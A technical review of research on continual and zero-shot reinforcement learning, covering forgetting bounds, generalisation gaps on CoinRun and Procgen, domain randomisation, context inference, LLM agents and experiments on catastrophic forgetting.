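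An average over an endless future weights all months equally, so December counts for a twelfth of the total for as long as bottles keep coming back. A discounted return gave the robot almost no reason in July to remember December's bottles. If the robot can relearn bottles in three days and earns nothing in that time, forgetting them loses 3/365, or 0.8%, of its reward. If using the network capacity that stores the skill for other things would earn more than that during the rest of the year, the robot should forget it. Kumar and colleagues therefore reserve the word "catastrophic" for the loss of information that is still useful.

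Limited memory creates the trade-off between stability and plasticity, and it can force an agent to keep learning even in an environment that never changes. If a robot works in a warehouse with two halls but can store the map of only one, it does best to overwrite the map each time it changes halls. Its regret per step never falls to zero, although standard theory expects a good learner's regret per step to do so.

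Kumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that predicts electricity prices by training a new network each month on the last twelve months of data. It wastes the computation of earlier months and can never learn anything that takes more than a year of data. The objective exposes these flaws, but an engineer still has to guess which knowledge will be needed later.

*To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei et al., 2026) works out when retaining past experience helps on the current task. It compares a learner that trains on all tasks so far with one that resets at each new task and trains only on that task, giving both the same number of updates. Old experience gives the first learner a head start, but if the tasks conflict, it also moves that learner's final solution away from the best one for the current task. The head start is a one-time gain, whereas the conflict adds error at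 every step. For example, if the head start saves 50 units of error in total and the conflict adds 0.1 per step, the advantage is gone after 500 steps. The paper calls this point the critical task duration. The analysis assumes that training converges within each task and leaves out the memory needed to store old data. The paper limits its claim to performance on the current task, and accepts full retention as the standard where remembering matters for its own sake.

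### Replies and later definitions

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, accept the idea of an agent that searches a set of policies forever, but reject the usual way of scoring it. Expected return assumes that one could restart the world and try again. A robot that broke its gripper in its first week cannot do that, and comparing it with an ideal robot that never broke its gripper shows little about how well it is learning now. They propose to judge the agent in the situations it actually got into. At each step $t$, compare the return the agent can expect from there with the return it could expect if it changed its policy by some rule $\phi$ (unrelated to the features above), such as always using one fixed policy:

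$$\rho(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid \phi \text{ applied}, h_t\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid \text{agent as it is}, h_t\big]\Big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to $t$, and $G_t$ is the discounted return over a long but finite horizon. If this regret goes to zero for every rule in a chosen set, the agent is hindsight rational with respect to that set. The definition does not require the Markov property or episodes, but it cannot rank agents. Two robots with different histories face different situations, so the one with lower regret may earn less reward. Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge that benchmarks may still have to use ordinary returns.

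Other work defines plasticity mathematically. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) uses a definition by Abel and colleagues (2025), which measures how much information flows from an agent's observations to its later actions, in the environment where that flow is largest. This includes influence that isn't useful, so an agent that reacts strongly to noise can be highly plastic in this sense and still learn nothing. Rojas and Lee extend the framework to agents that try to avoid bad outcomes as well as earn a high average reward, and show that the two standard kinds of risk measure do not fit continual learning. For example, a measure of the total reward up to a fixed time ignores everything after that time, and moving the time to infinity would require infinite memory.

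### A limit on forgetting

None of these definitions gives a number for how much an agent will forget. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that does. Their setting is a vision-language model, which answers questions about images by generating one token (a word or part of a word) after another and receives a single reward at the end. Let $\tilde{\pi}$ be the policy saved after the old task and $\pi$ the policy after further training, with expected rewards $\eta(\tilde{\pi})$ and $\eta(\pi)$ on the old task. Then

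$$\big|\eta(\tilde{\pi}) - \eta(\pi)\big| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde{\pi}, \pi)}$$

$B$ is the largest possible difference between the rewards of two answers to the same question, and $H$ is the maximum length of an answer. $\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence per token from the old policy to the new one, measured on the old task's questions and on partial answers that the old policy wrote.

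The proof has four steps:

1. The expected reward can change by at most $B$ times the total variation distance between the two distributions over answers, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers.
2. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the two distributions.
3. Jensen's inequality carries this over from single questions to the average question.
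4. The chain rule for KL divergence splits $D$ into a sum over tokens, which equals $H$ times the average per token.

Only the product of length and divergence matters, so a change that looks negligible for each token can be large over a long answer. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an average divergence of 0.001 per token, the bound gives:

| Maximum length $H$ | Total divergence | Largest possible loss |
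|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.71 |

A bound of 0.71 on a loss that ranges from 0 to 1 is too loose to help much, and at 2,000 tokens the bound reaches 1, so it rules out nothing. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.05 with 1,000 tokens would require an average divergence below 0.000005.

The bound is more useful for showing what to control, which is the divergence on the old task. Common training methods for language models already include a KL penalty, but they compute it on the current task. A model that learned to read medical images and is now learning navigation can have zero divergence on every navigation question and still answer the medical ones differently. The penalty protects the old task only if the two tasks' questions are similar enough. Measuring the divergence on the old task requires its questions, which the trainers may no longer have. Luo and colleagues' training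 algorithm therefore approximates it by penalising changes to the weights that matter most for the old behaviour, much as the older method of elastic weight consolidation does.

The proof also works for the warehouse robot. The floor and the boxes respond to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the transition probabilities cancel out of the KL divergence, and $B$ becomes the range of total reward in an episode.

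Under the inequality, a policy that stays close to its earlier version on an old task cannot lose much reward there, but it cannot gain much either, which rules out large backward transfer. However, a large divergence does not imply forgetting, because a model can give the same correct answers in different words and lose no reward.

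## Experiments on unseen tasks

Real tasks usually have a lot in common, and only experiments can show how much of it an agent learns. Most of these experiments train an agent on some versions of a problem, freeze its weights, and test it on other versions.

### Contexts and the generalisation gap

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this plan with a contextual Markov decision process:

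$$\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, p, r, x, \mathcal{C}, \rho_0(s \mid c), \mu(c) \rangle$$

The new parts are $\mathcal{C}$, a set of contexts, and $\mu(c)$, the probability of each context $c$. A context is whatever distinguishes one version of the problem from another, such as how slippery a warehouse floor is or the random seed a game uses to generate a level. It stays the same for a whole episode and can affect the transitions $p$, the rewards $r$, the starting states $\rho_0$ and the observation function $x$, but not the set of actions. Each context therefore defines one task in the sense used so far.

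The experimenter chooses a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. If $R(\pi, C)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ over the contexts in $C$, the generalisation gap is

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

A small gap between training and test return can be misleading as a sign of good generalisation. An agent that moves at random has a gap of about zero, and so does a competent agent whose test levels are easier than its training levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents by their test return first, and using the gap to break ties or when an owner needs assurance that performance will not drop after deployment.

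The choice of test contexts matters as much as the formula. In an example from the survey, a simulated robot trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1, so it never trains with low friction and low gravity together.

| Friction and gravity in the test | Kind of test |
|---|---|
| 0.7 and 1 | Interpolation: inside the training range |
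| 0.5 and 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation: familiar values in a new combination |
| 1.1 and 1.5 | Extrapolation: values outside the training range |

The survey also defines the middle kind as everything inside the convex hull of the training contexts. That hull is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), and the point (0.5, 0.5) lies outside it, so the survey's example doesn't fit its definition. Papers can avoid this problem by listing their test values. Kirk and colleagues expect standard methods to fail at extrapolation, because the agent doesn't learn in training what to do with values it has never seen.

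Many benchmarks cannot separate these cases, because a single seed determines everything about a level and the researcher can vary only the number of training levels. Benchmarks also tend to include changes that are easy to program. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state, such as the layout of a level, and 19 vary the dynamics.

In a zero-shot test, the policy may use everything it has observed since the episode began, so a robot can notice in its first metre that the floor is wet and slow down. It may not carry what it learned into a second test episode. Experiments that allow this carryover across several episodes measure adaptation, and their scores are not comparable with zero-shot ones.

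### How many levels an agent needs

For years researchers trained and tested agents on the same Atari games, so they could not tell whether an agent had learned to play or had memorised a route. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to test this. A character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without touching an obstacle. Only the coin earns a reward. A program generates each level from a seed.

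The experiment trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply. Each trained for 256 million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that keeps each update small. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs, for a small network and a deeper one called IMPALA.

| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: unseen | IMPALA: training | IMPALA: unseen |
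|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks fail a third of the unseen ones. The gap between training and test scores shrinks as training levels are added, but in the small network this is partly because its training score falls by ten points. The small network trained on 16,000 levels has a gap of only 1.7 points, against 6.9 for IMPALA trained on 2,000, yet IMPALA solves more unseen levels, so a smaller gap does not always indicate a better agent.

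The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it, 16,000 levels left a gap of about 12 points, and reducing the gap to one point took 64,000 levels.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost all of the games and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. Once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the training score in many games, which is unusual in machine learning. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to a natural curriculum, in which easy levels teach skills that help with harder ones.

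The same paper imitated the old Atari setup by giving agents the levels in a fixed order. The agents became competent on the first several levels, which looked like progress, but when the order was random, they performed poorly because they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

### What a gap looks like next to random play

Procgen is still in use, and Keshari (2026, *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*) found that its usual numbers lack a reference point. Keshari trained PPO agents on eight of the games and compared them with a random player on the same unseen levels, testing each trained network twice, once sampling actions from its probabilities and once always taking its most probable action.

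| Game | Random play | Actions drawn from the policy | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the same weights score five times as much as random play when actions are sampled from the policy, but half as much when the policy is deterministic. Keshari could not isolate the reason, but a likely one is that a deterministic policy that gets stuck keeps repeating its mistake, while randomness eventually frees it. The effect is reversed in Fruitbot, so no correction factor can convert one kind of score into the other. All 11 published Procgen codebases he examined that test on unseen levels sample actions from the policy, but nine never set this rule explicitly for evaluation.

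In Heist, the gap between scores on training and unseen levels is real but nearly meaningless, because the agents did no better than random play on the unseen levels. After 25 million steps, they scored 6.94 on their 200 training levels and 3.00 on unseen ones, where random play scores 3.15. Keshari's main runs lasted only 8 million steps, and his agents were weaker than usual, but the Heist result held in the longer runs.

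### When the best policy in training is a poor choice

The CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels suggest that a policy can be excellent on its training tasks and poor elsewhere, but agents with different training sets are not a clean comparison. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) uses the same training tasks for every agent. A DQN agent trains to reach a goal in a grid of four connected rooms from 40 starting situations. Its five versions differ only in how long they keep making random moves, from the first 50,000 steps to all 500,000. The replay buffer keeps every transition.

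All five agents ended with nearly the same return on the training tasks, but those that had explored longer did better on 40 new starting positions in the same rooms and on 40 tasks with doorways in places they had never seen. Training return alone was therefore not enough to choose which agent to deploy. The results are averages over 100 runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

A high training return only requires good decisions in the states that a good policy visits. A robot that always takes the shortest route from the loading dock doesn't need to know what to do behind the far shelves unless a test starts it there. Wider exploration adds such states to the buffer, which is large enough to keep them.

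*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) explains why practice in places off the best routes might help an agent on unseen tasks. Its example is a cross-shaped grid with the goal at the centre and four training tasks, each starting at the end of a different arm and with its own background colour. A policy that uses the agent's position to move towards the centre gets the maximum return. So does a policy that has learned "move down when the background is blue", because colour and direction always go together along the best routes. Only the first policy works when the background is a new colour, and a standard PPO agent in this grid did not generalise to new colours.

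Explore-Go begins each episode with a random number of steps of pure exploration, then trains the agent from the state it reaches. The agent sees every position with every colour, so colour no longer predicts the right move. In this grid, the agent handled unseen colours, and Explore-Go also improved results on Procgen. However, no action changes the background, so exploration cannot show the agent a new colour, and the network may still react to one unpredictably.

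A harder case is when the training tasks reward the wrong habit. Suppose a robot trains in ten warehouses, recognises each by its walls, and remembers where the charger is. Driving straight there takes 10 steps and searching takes 30, so training will favour memory, but in an eleventh warehouse only searching works. Exploring the first ten more would not help, because searching is slower in all of them. Training in more warehouses than the network can memorise does help, and the CoinRun table is consistent with this. An agent trained on unlimited levels solved about 98% of random levels. It would probably have scored about a point lower than an agent trained on only 100 levels when tested on those 100, but it scored more than 30 points higher on other levels.

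The claim therefore holds in both a mild form, where several policies tie in training, and a strong form, where the best policy in training is the wrong one.

### Making the training tasks more varied

Engineers who cannot train an agent in thousands of real warehouses can vary a simulated one. Domain randomisation changes simulator settings, such as friction, lighting or the weight of the boxes, from episode to episode. Kirk and colleagues point out that this amounts to creating a larger set of training contexts. If the range is wide enough to include the real warehouse, the agent has to interpolate rather than extrapolate.

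The method covers only the variations that its designers thought of and could program. A wider range of variations also makes learning slower and harder, and an agent that cannot tell which floor it is on may learn one cautious gait that is mediocre on all of them. One remedy, which OpenAI used for robots in 2019, is to adjust the range as the agent's performance changes. Random settings can also produce trivial tasks or impossible ones, such as a maze with no way through, so some newer methods train a second program to generate levels that are solvable and useful.

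Data augmentation changes what the agent sees without changing the task. In the CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues covered random rectangles of each image with random colours while training agents on 500 levels, and the agents then solved more unseen levels. Augmentation teaches the network that the right action does not depend on the altered details, so it hurts when the action does depend on them. For example, a robot cannot learn to sort boxes by colour from images with scrambled colours. Most augmentations change appearance because images are easy to recolour, whereas editing pixels cannot turn a recording of movement on a dry floor into one of movement on a wet floor.

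The timing of augmentation also matters, because strong augmentation during reinforcement learning makes the value targets noisier, which can stall learning. SECANT, a method Kirk and colleagues describe, first trains an expert on weakly augmented images and then distils it into a student that sees strongly augmented ones.

Standard ways of discouraging memorisation, such as penalising large weights, also helped in CoinRun, but adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of them. Combining the weight penalty, augmentation and batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside the network) helped little more than using one alone, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that all three address the same weakness. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) instead changes the network so that the policy learns to ignore unnecessary relations between parts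 of the state, which improved its results on unseen Procgen levels.

### Atari games with changed rules

Procgen levels differ in layout and appearance, but the rules of each game stay the same. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag et al., 2022) tests transfer between versions of Atari games with different rules, including harder versions that players could select with switches on the original cartridges. Game makers designed these versions decades ago and had no stake in the result. There are 72 versions of three games: 32 of Space Invaders, 24 of Breakout and 16 of Freeway. In Space Invaders, for example, the shields may move, the bombs may fall faster, or the invaders may be invisible.

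Rusu and colleagues trained a DQN-based agent on the basic version of each game for 200 million steps, then tested it on the other versions. They compared it with experts trained on each version for just as long. The basic-game agents usually did worse than the experts, although they transferred a surprising amount of skill. In "Timed Breakout", which has the same dynamics as ordinary Breakout but displays the time instead of the score, they even beat the experts.

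Transfer depended on the combination of changes, because each change affected the score differently depending on which others were active. Testing one change at a time would therefore not have predicted the result of several together. This is the same combinatorial problem as in the friction example, but in games that humans play.

After 10 million more training steps on the new version, a twentieth of what the experts had, the agent usually scored higher than both an untrained agent and one trained from scratch for the same number of steps. The comparison with training from scratch was needed because a new agent also learned a lot in 10 million steps in Freeway.

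The basic game was often not the best starting point, especially for versions with many changes. For each version, the researchers found the three best experts from other versions and had one of them, chosen at random, play each episode. In all three games, the median score was over 40% of the score of the version's own expert, better than starting from the basic game. This assumes the best three are already known, but identifying them takes practice on the new version. The results also come from the top three agents in a search over settings rather than from independent repeats, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

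### Working out the task while acting

A policy that must cope with dry and wet floors need not compromise if it can tell which one it is on. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare four ways to handle a hidden property such as the mass of a robot's body:

- **Hidden.** The agent trains on all the contexts without being told which it is in, much as in domain randomisation.
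- **Explicit.** The agent receives the true value as an extra input.
- **Predictive.** A network, the encoder, first learns to compress recent transitions into a short code that helps to predict the next state. Its weights are then frozen, and the policy learns to use the code.
- **Joint.** The encoder learns together with the policy, so the code keeps only what matters for choosing actions.

The table gives the area under the reward curve during training, averaged over ten runs.

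| Environment | What varies | Hidden | Explicit | Predictive | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Time between observations | 287,170 | 283,847 | 285,018 | 285,528 |
| Pendulum | Length | −115,649 | −80,745 | −108,771 | −78,892 |
| Mountain car | Engine power | 1,722 | 1,104,599 | 103,512 | 510,677 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Body mass | 57,552 | −20,673 | 53,651 | 62,282 |

Ndir and colleagues expected the explicit agent to set the upper limit on performance, but it came last on the four-legged robot. The context hardly matters in Cartpole, but it matters a great deal in mountain car, where the engine's power can be negative and the same command can push the car either way. These scores come from training contexts, so they measure how well each agent learns, not how well it generalises, but the paper also reports better zero-shot results than those of earlier methods that infer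 the context.

At the first step of a test episode, the agent has no transitions to infer anything from, so it may fall over before it can infer that the floor is wet.

An agent that gets several attempts at an unseen task can use the first to find out what the task is. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formalises this idea as a policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, C_t)$, where $C_t$ is the record of past states, actions and rewards. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed during the test, and all learning happens through the growing record. Training such an agent requires many different tasks, because it could memorise a small set and ignore the record.

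*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a generator of three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games that DeepMind built to supply unseen tasks. Populations of agents trained there in generations, each learning partly by distillation from the best agent of the previous one. The final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of the held-out tasks, and those tasks are also impossible for humans. For complex tasks unlike those the generator produced, the paper relied on a short period of further training.

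*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) added hidden rules to XLand that can turn objects into other objects. Its agent, AdA, gets several trials at each task. AdA keeps its memory when the world resets between trials, so it can experiment in one trial and use the result in the next.

XLand was not public, and *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) offers an open and much faster version on a two-dimensional grid. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses it, explains that the tasks are hard because the agent is not told the goal or the rules and has to work them out from what happens when it acts on objects. It also sees only a small area in front of it and gets one reward, at the end, if it has met the goal. The baseline agent in *XLand-MiniGrid* is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and its longest run lasted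 a trillion steps.

These agents adapt without changing their weights, but their training and test tasks mostly come from the same generator. The results are evidence that the agents can interpolate within a very large task space, and much weaker evidence of how they would perform on tasks outside it.

### Language models in environments they have not trained in

Language models bring broad knowledge to reinforcement learning, which might help them cope with environments that no generator covers. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in one environment at a time and tested them in the other four. The five environments are a web shop, question answering with a search engine, a crafting game, household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and a grid world with instructions (BabyAI).

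Within an environment, the gains carried over well. After training only on the easier web-shop tasks, the larger model's success on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. Across environments they mostly did not:

| Model | Average gain in the training environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 50.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 7 billion parameters | 41.5 points | 3.4 points |

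The small averages hide large gains and losses. Training the larger model on question answering raised its web-shop score from 28.6 to 47.1, because it learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. The same training lowered its ALFWorld score from 26.6 to 16.8. In 12 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and different test environment, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one.

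Training on BabyAI caused the largest drop, lowering the larger model's web-shop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the model coming to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI supplies at every step. However, the smaller model trained on the same lists and its web-shop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, which counts against this explanation. "Unseen" also has a weaker meaning here than in CoinRun, because the larger model scored 67.0 on BabyAI before any reinforcement learning, so part of the skill came from its original training on text. Whether much larger models behave the same way is an open question.

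*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues for training in far more environments, the approach that worked for CoinRun, because agents trained in a few fixed ones often collapse when the rules shift. Two groups have tried versions of this. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), a language model practises games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack over several episodes each, and is then tested on different games, such as Mastermind and mazes, where it has to work out a strategy as it plays. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) replaces real environments with a language model that simulates seven kinds, including web pages and command lines. The simulations can deliberately include rare difficulties, and agents trained with them outperformed agents trained only in real environments.

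Another approach is to teach the agent more about how its environment works. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model both to act in ALFWorld and to learn what its actions lead to. Its success rate in unseen ALFWorld households was 76.3%, compared with 66.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning. In a separate check, shuffling the records of what followed each action removed most of the benefit and making them random removed all of it, so the model must have been learning something true about the environment. On the web shop, where the model had never trained, success rose from 5.7% to 10.8%, while a model trained there with the same method reached 68.6%.

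## Experiments that teach an agent one task after another

Most tests on unseen tasks freeze the agent's weights first, so the agent cannot forget what it has learned. If training continues on a new task, the agent can forget, and a network with two weights is enough to show why.

### Two weights and two tasks

Suppose a network multiplies two inputs by the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results. In task A both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1, so A requires $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. In task B the first input is 1, the second is 0 and the correct output is −1, so B requires $w_1 = -1$. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. Training on A with both weights starting at zero therefore changes them equally, and training on B changes only $w_1$.

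| Stage | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output on A (should be 1) | Output on B (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After training on B | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| A solution to both | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The weights (−1, 2) solve both tasks, but training on B alone never reaches them, because only examples from A would change $w_2$. If training alternates between A and B, the value of $w_2$ after each round on B rises from 0.5 to 1.25, 1.63 and 1.81, and approaches 2, so repetition cures forgetting in this network.

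Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that a reinforcement learning agent influences the examples it learns from, even in an environment that never changes. A warehouse robot that has learned not to drop boxes stops visiting the states in which a box lies on the floor. Training no longer corrects its estimates for those states, but any update from its work at the shelves may still shift them. Each estimate is also trained on other estimates, so if training elsewhere makes one of them wrong, the error spreads to the states that lead there.

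### Forgetting inside a single game

Agents can forget even within a single Atari game, though this report has so far treated each game as one task. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) studied this in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, using Montezuma's Revenge, a game of rooms, keys and obstacles. Their agent, an improved version of DQN called Rainbow with an added bonus for exploring, reached a score of about 6,600 and then stopped improving, even with more training.

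The researchers copied the network and had the copy start every episode where the original had got stuck. The copy has its own weights, so what it learns about later rooms cannot harm the original's play in earlier ones. It scored up to 14,500. The original had got stuck because it could not learn from experience of later parts of the game without getting worse at the earlier part. A lack of exploration did not hold it back, since its replay buffer already held experience from beyond that point.

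Across the whole Atari collection, the same procedure improved Rainbow's score by a median of 25%. Training the original agent for twice as long gained only 3.3%, and doubling the size of its network gained 7.4%. Part of the 25% could be luck, since the agent gets a second attempt from a good position. But luck does not explain why the gap widened as training went on.

Fedus and colleagues also split games into segments by score, trained on one segment and measured the errors of the value estimates in the others. In Pong, training on one segment reduced the errors almost everywhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, it increased them in all the other segments they examined. In Breakout, training on late segments harmed the estimates for early segments more than the reverse. Forgetting can therefore happen within a single task when the states the agent is learning about change.

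### Four ways to park a car

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) tested whether some kinds of algorithm forget less than others when no method against forgetting is added. A simulated car must reach a marked parking space without a collision. The four tasks differ only in the angle of the spaces: perpendicular, 25° diagonal, 50° diagonal and parallel.

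They compared three algorithms:

- **PPO** is on-policy. It throws its experience away after each round of updates.
- **SAC** (soft actor-critic) is off-policy and learns from a replay buffer, which here holds one million steps.
- **Drama** learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO policy on experience that the model generates.

The researchers chose the reward and the training settings using perpendicular parking alone, because the designer of a continual agent does not know the later tasks. The agents then trained for 500,000 steps on each task in the order above, with regular tests on all four. The results are averages over five runs for PPO and SAC and three for Drama.

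PPO and Drama lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking as soon as training on the 25° spaces began, while SAC kept its skill until about step 1.25 million. Perpendicular parking made up half of SAC's replay buffer at step 1 million, a quarter at step 1.25 million and none by step 1.5 million. SAC was in effect still practising the old task while enough of that data remained, and its skill declined as the data ran out. The timing of this decline is better evidence for the role of replay than the comparison with PPO, because PPO and SAC also differ in other ways. Training SAC with a much smaller buffer would test the explanation directly.

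Drama learns a model of the car's physics, which stays useful because the physics is the same at every parking angle. Nolle and colleagues suggest that Drama did not do better because the policy trained inside the model is still specific to the current task, and so is as easy to overwrite as any other PPO policy.

In another experiment, each episode used one of the four tasks, chosen at random, for two million steps in total. The success rates came close to those of agents trained on a single task. The networks were therefore large enough for all four tasks, just as the two-weight network has room for A and B. When agents trained on the tasks in sequence, they lacked data from the earlier tasks.

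Replay does not suit an on-policy method such as PPO, so the researchers instead added elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. One setting controls the strength of the penalty, and another controls how much older tasks still count toward it.

| Strength | Weight kept by older tasks | Forward transfer | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
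| No penalty | – | 0.058 | −0.904 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.067 | −0.818 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.062 | −0.813 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.031 | −0.820 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.062 | −0.764 |

Forward transfer here is zero-shot, meaning the score on a task just before training on it minus the score of an untrained network. Backward transfer covers the first three tasks. Success rates cannot exceed 1, so the average on those three tasks ended below 0.1 for plain PPO and below 0.24 with the best penalty setting. The strongest penalty reduced forgetting no more than the weaker ones did, and it halved forward transfer.

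The study also shows how a badly designed task can look like a failure to learn continually. All three algorithms had trouble with parallel parking even when they trained on nothing else, and PPO's success rate was still about 60% after a million steps. The reward depended on how closely the car's direction matched the direction of the space, so a car that was parked just as well but faced the opposite way had to turn 180° to collect the full reward. After the researchers corrected this, the car stopped beside the space, and PPO learned to park only after another round of tuning.

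Agents trained on the tasks in reverse order, starting with parallel parking, did worse on the later tasks than agents that started with perpendicular parking. Nolle and colleagues suggest that the first task left a harmful bias. Since parallel parking had a misleading reward, the experiment cannot show whether the order or the reward caused the worse performance.

### How much task similarity matters

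A 25° change in angle erased PPO's skill, so tasks that look alike to a person can still conflict. Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis posted publicly in 2026, tried to measure how similarity relates to forgetting. The agent uses tabular Q-learning to cross a map of connected points in as few steps as possible. It trains for 2,500 episodes on one map, then 2,500 on a version with some of the layout shifted. Forgetting is the change in the number of steps it needs on the first map.

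Graham ran 100 trials at each of three map sizes, with ten degrees of change in each trial. Forgetting varied by up to about 7,000 steps, and similarity alone had no statistically significant effect. On the two smaller map sizes, average forgetting was high for the most similar pairs, fell by about half as pairs became less similar, then rose again for very different pairs. But there were few pairs at the extremes, and the pattern was not consistent across sizes. Graham suspects that similarity and complexity together affect forgetting.

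Graham's test procedure probably added to the scatter. During the test, the agent chooses actions by a softmax with a temperature of 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Ten steps from the goal, the best move is worth $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ and a step in the wrong direction $0.9^{11} \approx 0.31$. The agent therefore picks the better move only about twice as often as the worse one, so even a perfect table would produce a wandering path. Graham also measured forgetting as an absolute difference, so an agent that improved on the old map would count as having forgotten it.

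Studies of supervised networks have found the most forgetting when tasks are moderately similar, and Graham leaves open whether the same holds in reinforcement learning. The two-weight example suggests why a single measure of similarity may predict forgetting poorly. Tasks A and B conflict because they need different values of the same weight, $w_1$, and tasks that are alike in most respects can still conflict in this way.

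### Longer sequences of tasks

Wołczyk and colleagues trained SAC agents on the 20-task sequence of *Continual World*, with a million steps per task. They emptied the replay buffer at every task switch unless a method required otherwise, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

| Method | What protects the old tasks | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Nothing | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
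| L2 | A penalty on changing any weight | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| EWC | A penalty on changing important weights | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | A frozen part of the network for each task | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Perfect Memory | All past experience | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

Fine-tuning, which continues training on each new task, ended with a success rate of 0.05. The penalties almost eliminated forgetting but made the agent learn new tasks more slowly than a new network would. PackNet avoided both problems, though it must be told which task it faces and how many there will be. It reached 0.80, compared with 0.65 for training on all tasks at once with a method that evens out the scale of the rewards.

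The result for Perfect Memory seems to contradict the parking study, where replay preserved SAC's old skill. Perfect Memory's low forgetting score only reflects how little it learned. During the twentieth task, at most a twentieth of its buffer comes from that task, so most of the training goes to old ones. The parking study had only four tasks, and the buffer soon dropped its oldest data. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that full replay also hinders learning because it forces SAC's critic, the network that estimates values, to fit all the tasks together. Their other methods could let the critic forget old tasks, because it is separate from the policy network and used only for training on the current task.

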